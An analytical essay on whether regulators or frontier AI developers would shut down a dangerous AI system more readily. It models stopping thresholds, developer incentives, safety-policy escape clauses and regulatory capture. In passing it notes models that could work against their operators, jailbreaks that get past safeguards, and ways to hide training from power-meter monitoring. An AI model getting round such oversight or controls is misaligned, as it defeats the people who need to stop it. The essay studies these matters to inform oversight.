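# Whether regulators or AI developers are more biased toward keeping an AI system running

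## Define the decision and the measure of bias

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build these models and sell access to them. Some may be dangerous. A model might help an attacker break into computer systems, help an untrained person make a weapon, or work against the people who run it. Testing before release does not settle which models are dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models by the dangerous capabilities they could have, because a developer may not yet know which ones they do have. It recommends repeating the risk assessment whenever significant new information turns up after release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two reasons this can happen. Tests can miss a danger, and people can find ways to get more out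 of a released model, for example by connecting it to other software.

By the time such evidence appears, the system is in use, and someone has to decide whether to stop it. That decision could belong to the developer, the company that built and runs the system, or to a regulator, a public body outside the company with legal power over whether the system may run. Both have their own reasons to keep it running, and a legislator or board member deciding where to put the authority needs to know which would stop it more readily. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts a real case from June 2026, when an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for every customer within hours.

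The law on who decides is still forming. In the European Union, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* currently lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the United States, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on July 23, but it has not become law. In late November, Lieu still wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complained that such proposals leave unclear who would activate the switch, what it would turn off and what would justify using it.

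### What a shutdown ends, and who can see it

Shutting down a frontier model can mean withdrawing it from users or ending the developer's internal use of it, such as for writing code or running experiments. It can also mean halting the training that produces the model or its next version. Each can happen without the others. For example, a company could cut off every customer but keep using the model to write its own software.

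O'Brien, Ee and Williams listed many measures that restrict an AI system but leave it running, such as blocking particular users, capping how many requests the model answers, filtering its outputs and forbidding high-stakes uses. Their shutdown measures were removing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, destroying the model and its data, and banning its return before an independent review. Their scheme assumes that the developer still controls access. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone with enough computers can run a copy, and neither the developer nor a regulator can shut it down.

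Outsiders can easily tell when a company withdraws an AI system from users, because customers lose access, their applications break and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared four regulatory schemes and showed that internal use has no such visible effects. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, go furthest, requiring large developers to send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every quarter. But the state doesn't receive the test data behind the summary, and neither law includes a way to check it. The EU requires its most detailed reports only when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper also pointed out that internal systems change continuously and split into variants, which makes even an honest announcement hard to interpret. If a company reports that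 it has stopped using a model internally, an outsider would still need to ask whether its teams are using versions adapted from that model.

This blind spot includes the systems where the stakes may be highest. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) assumes that companies will use the most advanced systems they build internally before anyone else uses them. Kwon and Casper noted that internal versions often have fewer safeguards and more access, including the ability to launch training runs.

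A halt to training may be partly visible from outside the company. Training a large model draws power in a rhythm, as thousands of chips compute and then exchange results, and a meter on the building can detect that rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data. When the operator made no attempt to hide training and the meter took at least two readings a second, the method caught at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best hiding strategy tested concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale training, hiding also took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. These findings are encouraging, but they come from a simulation, and someone has to install the meter. The meter also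 wouldn't identify the model being trained, so halting one run and starting another might look much like continuing the first.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to prove that large training runs have halted. One is to show that the chips cannot support such a run, for example by restricting the connections between small groups of them. The other is to account for enough of the chips' working hours to rule one out. Either would require more access than outsiders ordinarily have.

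Regulators' legal powers mainly cover AI systems offered to outside users. The EU rule provides for withdrawal and recall, which apply to products on a market. The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers companies that offer a model to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An order under the bill could require a company to stop inference, the running of a trained model to produce outputs. That might include internal use, and the government could check compliance by audit or on-site inspection. But the bill does not list a halt to training among the actions an order could require. Comparisons of how readily developers and regulators stop AI systems are therefore mostly comparisons of withdrawals from users. A developer may also have ended internal uses or abandoned training runs, or refused to, without anyone outside the company knowing.

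### Two ways to be wrong

A wrongful stop shuts down a system that was safe enough to run, and a wrongful continuation leaves a dangerous system running. Whether a decision was wrongful depends on how safe the system really was, which the decider could not know at the time, so even a careful decider will sometimes make one of these errors.

Shutting down a safe system and leaving a dangerous one running can both do serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a sudden shutdown can break the applications customers have built on a model, and that in some industries the disruption could lead to deaths. The disruption also grows the longer a model is in use. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues note that few people had come to depend on either by then. Shutting down a model that hospitals and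 banks have used for a year would be more disruptive. The harm from leaving a dangerous system running depends on the system, and for a frontier model it could at worst be a catastrophe.

A decider working from a given set of evidence can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) describes this tradeoff using signal detection theory, the study of how to tell a signal from noise. A decider who lowers the threshold for raising an alarm catches more real dangers but also raises more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how likely danger was to begin with and on the value of each outcome. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once.

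### The stopping threshold

Suppose the decider puts the probability that the system is dangerous at p. It loses an amount a if it stops a safe system, b if it stops a dangerous one and c if it leaves a dangerous one running. It loses nothing if it leaves a safe one running. Its expected losses are then:

- from stopping: (1 − p)a + pb
- from letting the system run: pc

Stopping is the better choice when (1 − p)a + pb < pc. Collecting the terms in p gives a < p(a + c − b), so the decider stops when

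p > a / (a + c − b).

The right-hand side is the stopping threshold, the probability of danger above which this decider shuts the system down. If b is at least as large as c, the decider gains nothing by preventing the harm, so no probability of danger is high enough to make it shut the system down.

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *How do physicians decide to treat* describes the threshold as the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the classic version, which Pauker and Kassirer built from four values, one for each combination of treating or not treating a patient who is or is not ill. Their model yields the formula above if shutdown replaces treatment, danger replaces disease, and the value of not treating a healthy patient is set to zero. *Piloting a new method to estimate action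 thresholds in medicine* gives examples showing that the threshold can vary widely. Doctors may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because untreated malaria kills quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy, because it does so much damage.

Four deciders, with figures chosen only for illustration, show what the formula does:

| Decider | a: stops a safe system | b: stops a dangerous system | c: leaves a dangerous system running | Stops when danger is likelier than |
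|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 10 | 0 | 990 | 1% |
| A developer that loses the revenue either way and has capped liability | 10 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| A regulator sure to be blamed for harm | 1 | 0 | 99 | 1% |
| A regulator that hears complaints about any stop and escapes most blame for harm | 5 | 3 | 13 | 33% |

Each row can use its own units, because multiplying a whole row by ten leaves its threshold unchanged. The public's losses might be in lives and money, the developer's in revenue, and the regulator's in careers and budgets, but only the ratio between a and c − b matters. Larger stakes alone therefore do not make a developer with billions at risk more biased than a regulator risking only its reputation. The regulator who is sure to be blamed has far less to lose than the public on every count, yet stops the system at the same threshold the public would want.

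A body is biased toward running the system if its stopping threshold is higher than the one that would serve the public best. On these figures the developer is biased, almost entirely because its liability is capped. If it had to bear the full 990, its threshold would drop to just over 1%. The regulator in the last row is more biased than the developer. At a 5% chance of danger, the public would want the system off, but both bodies would leave it on. At 20%, the developer would stop it and this regulator still would not. The other regulator is less biased than the developer, since it would stop at 1% and the developer at 9%. Under this formula, which body is more biased depends on what each stands to lose, not on whether it is a regulator or a developer.

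Losses that come with any stop, right or wrong, have an especially strong effect on the threshold. They add the same amount to a and b, which cancels in the denominator, so only the numerator grows. Adding 5 to both raises the complaint-hearing regulator's threshold from 33% to 67%, and adding 10 means it never stops the system. Lost revenue and status-quo bias, a preference for the present state of affairs because it is the present one, both have this effect.

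The public's 1% threshold rests on the figure of 990 for the harm a dangerous frontier model would do, and people disagree enormously about that harm. If the figure were 90, the public's threshold would be 10%. The developer, at 9%, would then be slightly too quick to stop, and what looked like bias would have been a disagreement about the size of the danger. Whether a body is biased therefore depends on the harm estimate, but we need only two bodies' own thresholds to tell which would keep the system running longer given the same evidence.

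The formula also allows only two choices, full shutdown or no action, but a smaller measure can change the threshold for a shutdown. Suppose a restriction causes the public a loss of 2 when the system is safe and a loss of 99, a tenth of the full harm, when it is not. The public should then impose the restriction when the chance of danger is above about 0.2%, and shut the system down only above about 7.5%, instead of the original 1%. A body that only restricts a model with a 5% chance of danger may therefore be doing what the public would want. Anyone judging whether that body is biased should first find out whether a workable restriction was available.

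### Telling bias from ignorance, delay and hostility

A regulator or company can leave a dangerous system running without being biased toward running it. Suppose a regulator's threshold for stopping a system is a 1% chance of danger, and after reading a company's summary it puts the chance at 0.5%. The company's engineers put it at 8%, and the company's threshold is 9%. Neither stops the system. The regulator would have stopped it if it had known the engineers' estimate, while the company knew the estimate and kept the system running.

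Writers on AI regulation often describe developers as biased and regulators as poorly informed. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) lists seven assumptions behind its recommendations, including that developers' incentives do not align with the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. None of the seven concerns regulators' incentives. That may be a reasonable simplification for a paper on how to write rules, but someone choosing between the two bodies needs to consider those incentives too, since a regulator can be both poorly informed and biased.

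Economists studying expert decisions have tried to separate the decision threshold from the accuracy of the probability estimate, p. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) considers decision-makers who have the same information and know the true probabilities but weigh the two errors differently. They use different cutoffs, so they can reach different decisions on identical cases. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) adds differences in skill, in a model of doctors diagnosing urinary tract infections. Each doctor receives a signal about the patient, which is less noisy for more skilled doctors. In the terms used here, payoffs set the threshold and skill determines how close p is to the true probability.

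Ignorance and bias need different remedies. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues for supervisors, public officials with the power to gather information from inside the companies and wide discretion in using it. These powers would help an ignorant regulator a good deal. A biased regulator would know more and still leave the system running, and wide discretion would allow it to do so. But bias can also cause ignorance, as when a developer skips a test because a bad result would oblige it to stop, or a regulator avoids asking for the results for the same reason.

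Delay is a separate fault from bias. A slow body has the right threshold but acts late, because the evidence reaches it late or its procedures take time. Kwon and Casper recorded that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, although both require a report within 24 hours when death or serious injury is imminent. Two state regulators with identical thresholds could therefore stop the same system almost two weeks apart. In the EU, officials can open a structured dialogue with the company before they request any measure, according to the AI Act Service Desk text. As a rough test, a merely slow body should also be slow to let the system back on, whereas a biased one will tend to be slow to stop it and quick to allow it to restart.

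Hostility to a particular firm biases a regulator toward shutdown, but only for that firm. A government that dislikes one company may shut down its model on evidence it would ignore in a rival's. We can test for this by asking whether the government would treat another company's model the same way on the same evidence. Rozenshtein noted of the June order that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, which is relevant to this test. A regulator with a shutdown threshold of 0.1% for a company it dislikes and 33% for everyone else is biased toward keeping systems running in nearly every case it will face, even if its one famous decision was a shutdown.

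Such mixed thresholds can also make the statistics misleading. The 2019 work on machine learning shows that when deciders vary their cutoffs from case to case, their combined record can look worse than their information would allow, and even worse than chance. An analyst who saw only the totals could conclude that the regulator was incompetent even if it had judged the danger well but applied a different standard to each firm.

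### Why counting stops misleads

Counting how often each body has stopped a system can misrank their bias, because the count also depends on the evidence each body sees. Suppose a developer stops a system when the chance of danger reaches 9%, and a regulator does so at 1%. Over several years, the developer's own tests turn up ten cases with a 20% chance of danger, and it stops all ten. The regulator, which sees only what companies send, meets ten cases with a 0.5% chance and stops none. The count makes the developer look far more willing to stop a system, although it would tolerate nine times the risk.

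A better comparison uses borderline cases, meaning the weakest evidence on which a body stopped a system and the strongest evidence on which it left one running. This requires knowing what the body knew when it decided, which for most decisions is recorded in internal documents. This information is also much harder to collect for developers, because they don't announce decisions to leave a system running.

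Hindsight distorts the record further. Suppose a hundred systems each have a 5% chance of being dangerous, and five turn out to be. On the public's figures, stopping a safe system is a loss of 10 and letting a dangerous one run is a loss of 990. Stopping all hundred would then lose 950 and letting them all run would lose 4,950, so stopping them is clearly right. Yet anyone who reviewed the stops one at a time, knowing which systems were dangerous, would find that 19 out of 20 had stopped a safe system.

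In practice the reviewer would not have full knowledge, and the five good stops would look no better than the rest because the harm they prevented never happened. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to the June order partly on the ground that no jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) disclosed to the company had led to a harmful result. That is some evidence of safety, but the record would look the same if the government had acted in time. A body that let all hundred systems run would seem to have been right in 95 cases, and might not encounter one of the other five for some years.

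## Count what the developer loses by stopping

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the company's IPO filing, reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $183 million a day. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November, or $137 million a day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Both figures cover the whole company. Withdrawing one model would cost the developer only the sales that customers did not move to its other models.

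A manufacturer that stops selling a product saves the cost of making it, but an AI developer saves much less because it has already committed to paying for computers. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Its adjusted operating margin for the quarter was 11%, so an 11% fall in revenue with no fall in costs would have wiped out the profit. But the company had $131 billion on hand, nearly eight times the quarter's revenue, so a shutdown of a few weeks would hurt it without threatening its survival.

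A fall in the share price could matter more than the lost sales. Anthropic went public on November 19, and investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A 10% fall would cost shareholders $175 billion, more than ten times the third quarter's revenue. Founders and staff who own shares would bear part of that loss. An engineer holding $5 million of stock would lose $500,000, and the company might be asking that engineer whether the model is safe.

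Whether stopping makes the shares fall is less clear. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay to its next model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and the shares jumped (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to the release, which Amodei might extend in January, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described a delay to training. Either way, the jump counts against the idea that investors automatically punish caution. But investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was very capable, or hoped that the legislation Amodei proposed would slow rivals too. The delay was also short and took nothing away from paying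 customers. Investors might react very differently if the company withdrew its best-selling model indefinitely.

A developer that stops a model for long enough can lose customers permanently. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, put recurring revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at $2.5 billion a year. Customers had built it into the systems that test and release their software, and replacing it would take considerable work, so they would probably wait out a week-long stop. But if a stop lasted long enough for them to rebuild around a rival's model, the work of switching back would keep them from returning. A developer that doesn't know how long a stop will last has to consider that risk.

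### Rivals and the model's own research

PitchBook put the half-life of leads on AI benchmarks at six to twelve months. At that rate, a company that stood still for six weeks would lose about 8% to 15% of its lead. That is a modest loss for one short pause, but a company that expects to pause often or for long would expect to lose much more.

The larger worry is that stopping a model could slow the work on its successors. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI help build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure how far this had gone in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data and staff interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team judged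 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them. Their subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

Taken at face value, those numbers mean that without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate instead of twice, a loss of 40%. Ending internal use of only the newest model would slow progress less, because researchers could fall back on the previous one. But the people giving it up might feel a much larger loss. Brinsa recounted informal polls in which staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

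What a developer loses depends on the kind of shutdown. If it withdraws a model from users, it loses revenue but can still use the model for research. Ending internal use takes away that research help but can leave revenue intact. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed in August an internal system called Model 2 that it had no plans to release. Shutting that system down would lose no sales, though it might slow research. So a company that readily withdraws products from customers could still be very reluctant to give up a model it uses itself.

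### Why a company's worth limits what it fears

A company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. If a disaster would cost the public $10 trillion and the company responsible is worth $1.75 trillion, its owners can lose at most $1.75 trillion, and the victims or the government bear the rest. This limits c in the threshold formula, the developer's loss from leaving a dangerous system running.

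The effect has a simple form. Suppose a stop costs the developer a share x of its worth, W, whether or not the system is dangerous, so that a = b = xW. Suppose also that a disaster would bankrupt it, so that c = W. The threshold is then

xW / (xW + W − xW) = x.

A developer that expects a stop to cost 5% of its worth will stop at a 5% chance of danger, whether the disaster would cost the public $2 trillion or $200 trillion. If it also thinks there is only a 50% chance that a court would hold it responsible, its expected loss from a disaster halves and the threshold doubles to 10%. On this reasoning, a company with other large businesses should stop sooner than one that depends on its models for income. Google's parent company earns most of its money from advertising, so withdrawing a model would probably cost it a smaller share of its worth than it would cost Anthropic.

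This counts only money. Founders and staff would have to live through a catastrophe like everyone else, and some of them joined the company because they feared one. For them, c may be far higher than an estimate based on the company's balance sheet, though nobody knows how much higher.

An older model that is ready to take over lowers both a and b, because customers can keep working and the developer keeps most of its revenue. In the earlier illustration, the developer lost 10 from any stop and 110 from leaving a dangerous system running, which gave a threshold of 9%. If a replacement cut the loss from a stop by four-fifths, the threshold would drop to under 2%. The public's threshold would also fall, from 1% to 0.2%, because the public loses less when the service continues. The developer would still be biased, but the range of danger levels at which it kept running a system the public wanted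 off would shrink from about eight percentage points to less than two. The older model must not have the same fault, though, and a jailbreak that works on the new model may also work on the old one.

### What pushes the developer to stop

Some pressures come into play only after harm has happened. Lawsuits and a ruined reputation raise c, up to the limit of the company's worth. Others come into play as soon as people believe a system is dangerous, whether or not they are right. Staff may resign, for example, or customers may leave. If such reactions cost the developer r for as long as it keeps the system running, it stops when

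p > (a − r) / (a + c − b).

For the developer in the illustration, an r of 5 would halve the threshold from 9% to 4.5%. An r of 10 would bring it to zero, so the company would stop at any sign of danger.

The threat of resignation works only if staff know about the danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary safety policy, commits it to showing unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. It also rules out contracts that stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. On its transparency pages, Anthropic (2026) describes an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy. These measures make r larger, but one departure may still do the company little harm. The newsletter The State of AI discussed a resignation at Anthropic over catastrophic risk shortly before the share sale, which went ahead.

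Concern for reputation can push a developer toward stopping a system or toward keeping it running. Nolan noted that the November delay came as Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally, which fits the view that such criticism has some influence. Yet *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico account that the company had earlier resisted government requests to withdraw its Fable 5 model voluntarily, even though Bove thought open hostility with the administration could endanger its plans to go public.

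Anthropic also has a governance body meant to counter profit motives. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. This helps directors justify sacrificing revenue for safety if shareholders object, but it doesn't require them to do so.

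The trust has limited influence over the decision. Under the safety policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do in response. The board and the trust usually hear afterwards. They must approve the assessment only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz concluded that founders and employees, many of whom own shares, can together overrule the trust.

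### What the safety policies promise

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with safety policies from two other developers: the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

| Developer | What it promises | Escape clause | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has a highly capable model (or soon will) and clear evidence that no rival soon will | The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer |
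| OpenAI | To release a model with "High" dangerous capability only with sufficient safeguards, and to halt development at "Critical" until it has specified adequate ones | OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, provided it announces the change, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully and stays more protective than the rival | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee |
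| Google DeepMind | To make a model that reaches a critical capability level generally available only after approving the safety case for it | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | An internal governance body |

All three policies deal mainly with decisions before release. The main sections of Anthropic's policy don't specify any evidence that would require the company to withdraw a model customers already use. For such cases, the company commits only to "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment.

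OpenAI's promise is the firmest on paper, because it requires safeguards by default and treats a rival's conduct only as grounds for an exception. Anthropic's earlier policy made a similar promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

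That argument may be right, in which case a stop by the leading developer would harm the public as well as the company, and the public's threshold for stopping is higher than it first appears. But every developer can make the same argument at the same time, and each judges for itself how close its rivals are. A promise to stop that lapses when rivals get close won't bind a developer when it is most tempted to keep going. One sign of good faith is asking for rules that would bind every developer, including the one asking, and Anthropic does recommend that outside bodies judge all developers' safety arguments.

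Companies can also rewrite these policies. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Its board must consult the trust before approving changes, but no outsider can block them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) expected developers to change any threshold they had crossed without harm. A new policy on the pace of development should follow by January 15, 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

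*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, argued that neither management policy, nor customers, nor the partners financing the computers could be relied on to restrain development. Since then, the companies have shown more restraint than that argument suggests. In September, OpenAI shelved a model after disappointing safety tests. In October, Mowshowitz took Anthropic's filing to mean that it would not slow down on its own, but within five weeks Anthropic announced the six-week delay. Both decisions held back unreleased models, though, which is easier than shutting down a model already in use.

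### Judging its own threshold

Most of these promises take effect only when the company decides that its model has crossed a threshold. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, noted that Google lists its Gemini 4 Argon model as not having reached the critical levels for automating or accelerating AI research, a judgment Google made itself. Anthropic's threshold for research is an observed or expected doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to automation. Crossing it gives the company duties, including an outside review if it removes important information from a risk report. Crossing the threshold is also one of the two conditions for the promise to delay.

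According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. METR read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early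 warning threshold.

This kind of measurement cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's own main analysis gave 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 from uncertainty in the models' scores alone. The odds that the threshold had been met were close to even, but Anthropic's public wording was a plain "not yet", and the error happened to favour the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that Anthropic's filing in early November said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected.

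This evidence has limits. Anthropic acknowledged the uncertainty in its private estimate, so the fault lay in what it told the public, not in what it believed. No decision to stop depended on the wording, since METR agreed that the risk was low. Outsiders with no shares in the company were also no better at foreseeing the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the independent researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

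A single case can show that a developer's public self-assessment may favour the developer when a threshold is close, and that a reviewer with access can catch this, but not how often it happens. For that we would need many assessments and a count of how many of their errors favoured the company. The few assessments that exist give mixed evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the same research risk. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence in another report was generally represented clearly. The August report itself disclosed that filters against biological weapons work had been off for some contractor conversations for eleven months, which the company had no commercial reason to publicise.

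These reviews also exist only because Anthropic allowed them. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the acceleration. It also had the right to veto publication of another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing. A developer that allows no outside review will have no such errors on its record, but that is not a reason to think better of it.

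### Escalation of commitment

People often keep putting money and effort into a failing course of action they chose, partly to justify the choice. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. It could raise a developer's threshold for shutting down a model, because doing so means admitting that releasing it may have been a mistake. It could also lower the developer's estimate of the danger, if the people who approved the release interpret new evidence too favorably.

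Much of the early evidence came from laboratory experiments with students. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) looked for the same effect in real firms, using nine years of data on 132 California banks. When a borrower looks unlikely to repay, a bank should set money aside for the loss and eventually write the loan off. Both steps amount to admitting that the loan was bad. If escalation is real, the managers who made the loans should be slower to take these steps than their successors. Consistent with this, turnover among senior managers predicted larger provisions for losses and more write-offs.

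The result has other possible explanations. A new manager has a selfish reason to recognise bad loans at once, since the predecessor takes the blame and later results look better by comparison. Or a bank's owners may sense that its loans are going bad and replace the managers for that reason, in which case the hidden losses caused the turnover. The study is still relevant here under either explanation. If the people who made a decision are slower than newcomers to recognise its failure, whoever has the authority to stop a model should probably not be the person who released it.

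It is hard to say whether the effect is as strong among AI developers. Missed payments give a bank regular and fairly clear evidence that a loan is bad, but a dangerous model may show nothing alarming until it does harm, which leaves its developer more room for wishful thinking. Developers also have ordinary financial reasons to hesitate that bank managers lack, because shutting down a model gives up future revenue, while writing off a loan only records money that is mostly gone. But developers employ safety researchers who did not decide to release the model and who may gain standing by finding faults in it. Developers can also retire a suspect model by releasing its successor, without admitting that anything was wrong.

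The bank study points to a change of managers as the remedy, but Anthropic is unlikely to change its managers soon. Dario Amodei and Sam McCandlish, the responsible scaling officer, together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and both are co-founders. Mowshowitz expected the founders to keep running the company indefinitely.

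## Count what pushes the regulator to let a system run

A regulator loses no revenue when it shuts down a model, but the officials who make the decision may suffer for it. The developer can attack them in public, complain to their political superiors or decline to hire them later. Such losses come with almost any stop, right or wrong, and they sharply raise the threshold for stopping. The regulator in the earlier illustration stopped a system at a 1% chance of danger because everyone would blame it for harm. If every stop also brought that regulator a loss of 10, a would rise from 1 to 11 and b from 0 to 10, and the threshold would rise to 11%, above the developer's 9%.

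### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in 1971. A favourable decision brings a few firms a large gain, so they work hard to get it. The loss is spread across millions of people, each of whom loses too little to oppose it.

Suppose leaving a suspect model running for another month is worth $1 billion to its developer and exposes Americans to an expected harm of $3.4 billion. The public loses more than three times what the company gains, but the loss is only about $10 a person. Hardly anyone would write to Congress over $10, while the company could hire many lobbyists and still profit. Businesses that have built the model into their products would probably side with the company, and they are also easy to organise.

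Sam Peltzman, another economist, extended the argument in 1976. An official who needs political support from both firms and voters will rarely give the industry everything it wants, because each further concession pleases the firms a little less and annoys the voters a little more. On this account, capture should raise a regulator's threshold for stopping a system, but not so high that the regulator would never stop one, and the threshold should fall again when the public is paying attention.

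A lenient decision doesn't prove that the industry has captured the regulator. Under the strict test in Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, anyone alleging capture has to give a defensible account of the public interest and show that policy moved away from it, toward what the industry wanted. They also have to show that the industry intended the shift and did something that plausibly caused it.

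Few claims of regulatory capture in AI would pass this test. People who disagree about how much harm a dangerous model would do will also disagree about whether a lenient decision went against the public interest. Even if they agreed, proving intent and cause would require records of private meetings. And if the decision served the public interest, a developer's lobbying for it doesn't count as capture, however hard it lobbied.

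A legislator choosing between regulator and developer needs less proof of the cause, since a regulator whose threshold for shutting a system down is too high is biased whatever the reason. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. For example, limits on lobbying would do little to change the decisions of an official who is only afraid of looking foolish.

### Going easy to avoid complaints

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) showed how that fear could bias an official who takes no bribes and wants to serve the public. In the model, a regulator makes either a tough or a generous decision about a firm, such as cutting the prices an electricity company may charge or leaving them alone. The tough decision is right if the firm's costs are low, and the generous one is right if they are high. Low and high costs are equally likely. The regulator sees only an imperfect signal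 of the costs, which is more accurate for able regulators than for weak ones. Both kinds of regulator want to decide well, but they also want outsiders, such as professional peers and future employers, to think they are able.

The firm knows its true costs. It announces in advance that it will expose the regulator's mistake if a decision is too tough and keep quiet if it is too generous. Leaver called exposing a mistake this way a "squawk".

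Some figures show why the threat works. Suppose half of all regulators are able and read the costs correctly 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and manage 60%. If both kinds follow their signals, an outsider who sees a generous decision learns nothing and puts the chance that the regulator is able at 50%. A tough decision that proves right raises this to 60%, and one that proves wrong lowers it to 20%. When the signal calls for toughness, following it gives each kind of regulator an expected reputation of:

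- weak: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%
- able: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

Being lenient gives an able regulator and a weak one the same 50%. So the able regulator does better by being tough, and the weak one does better by being lenient, which hides its weakness.

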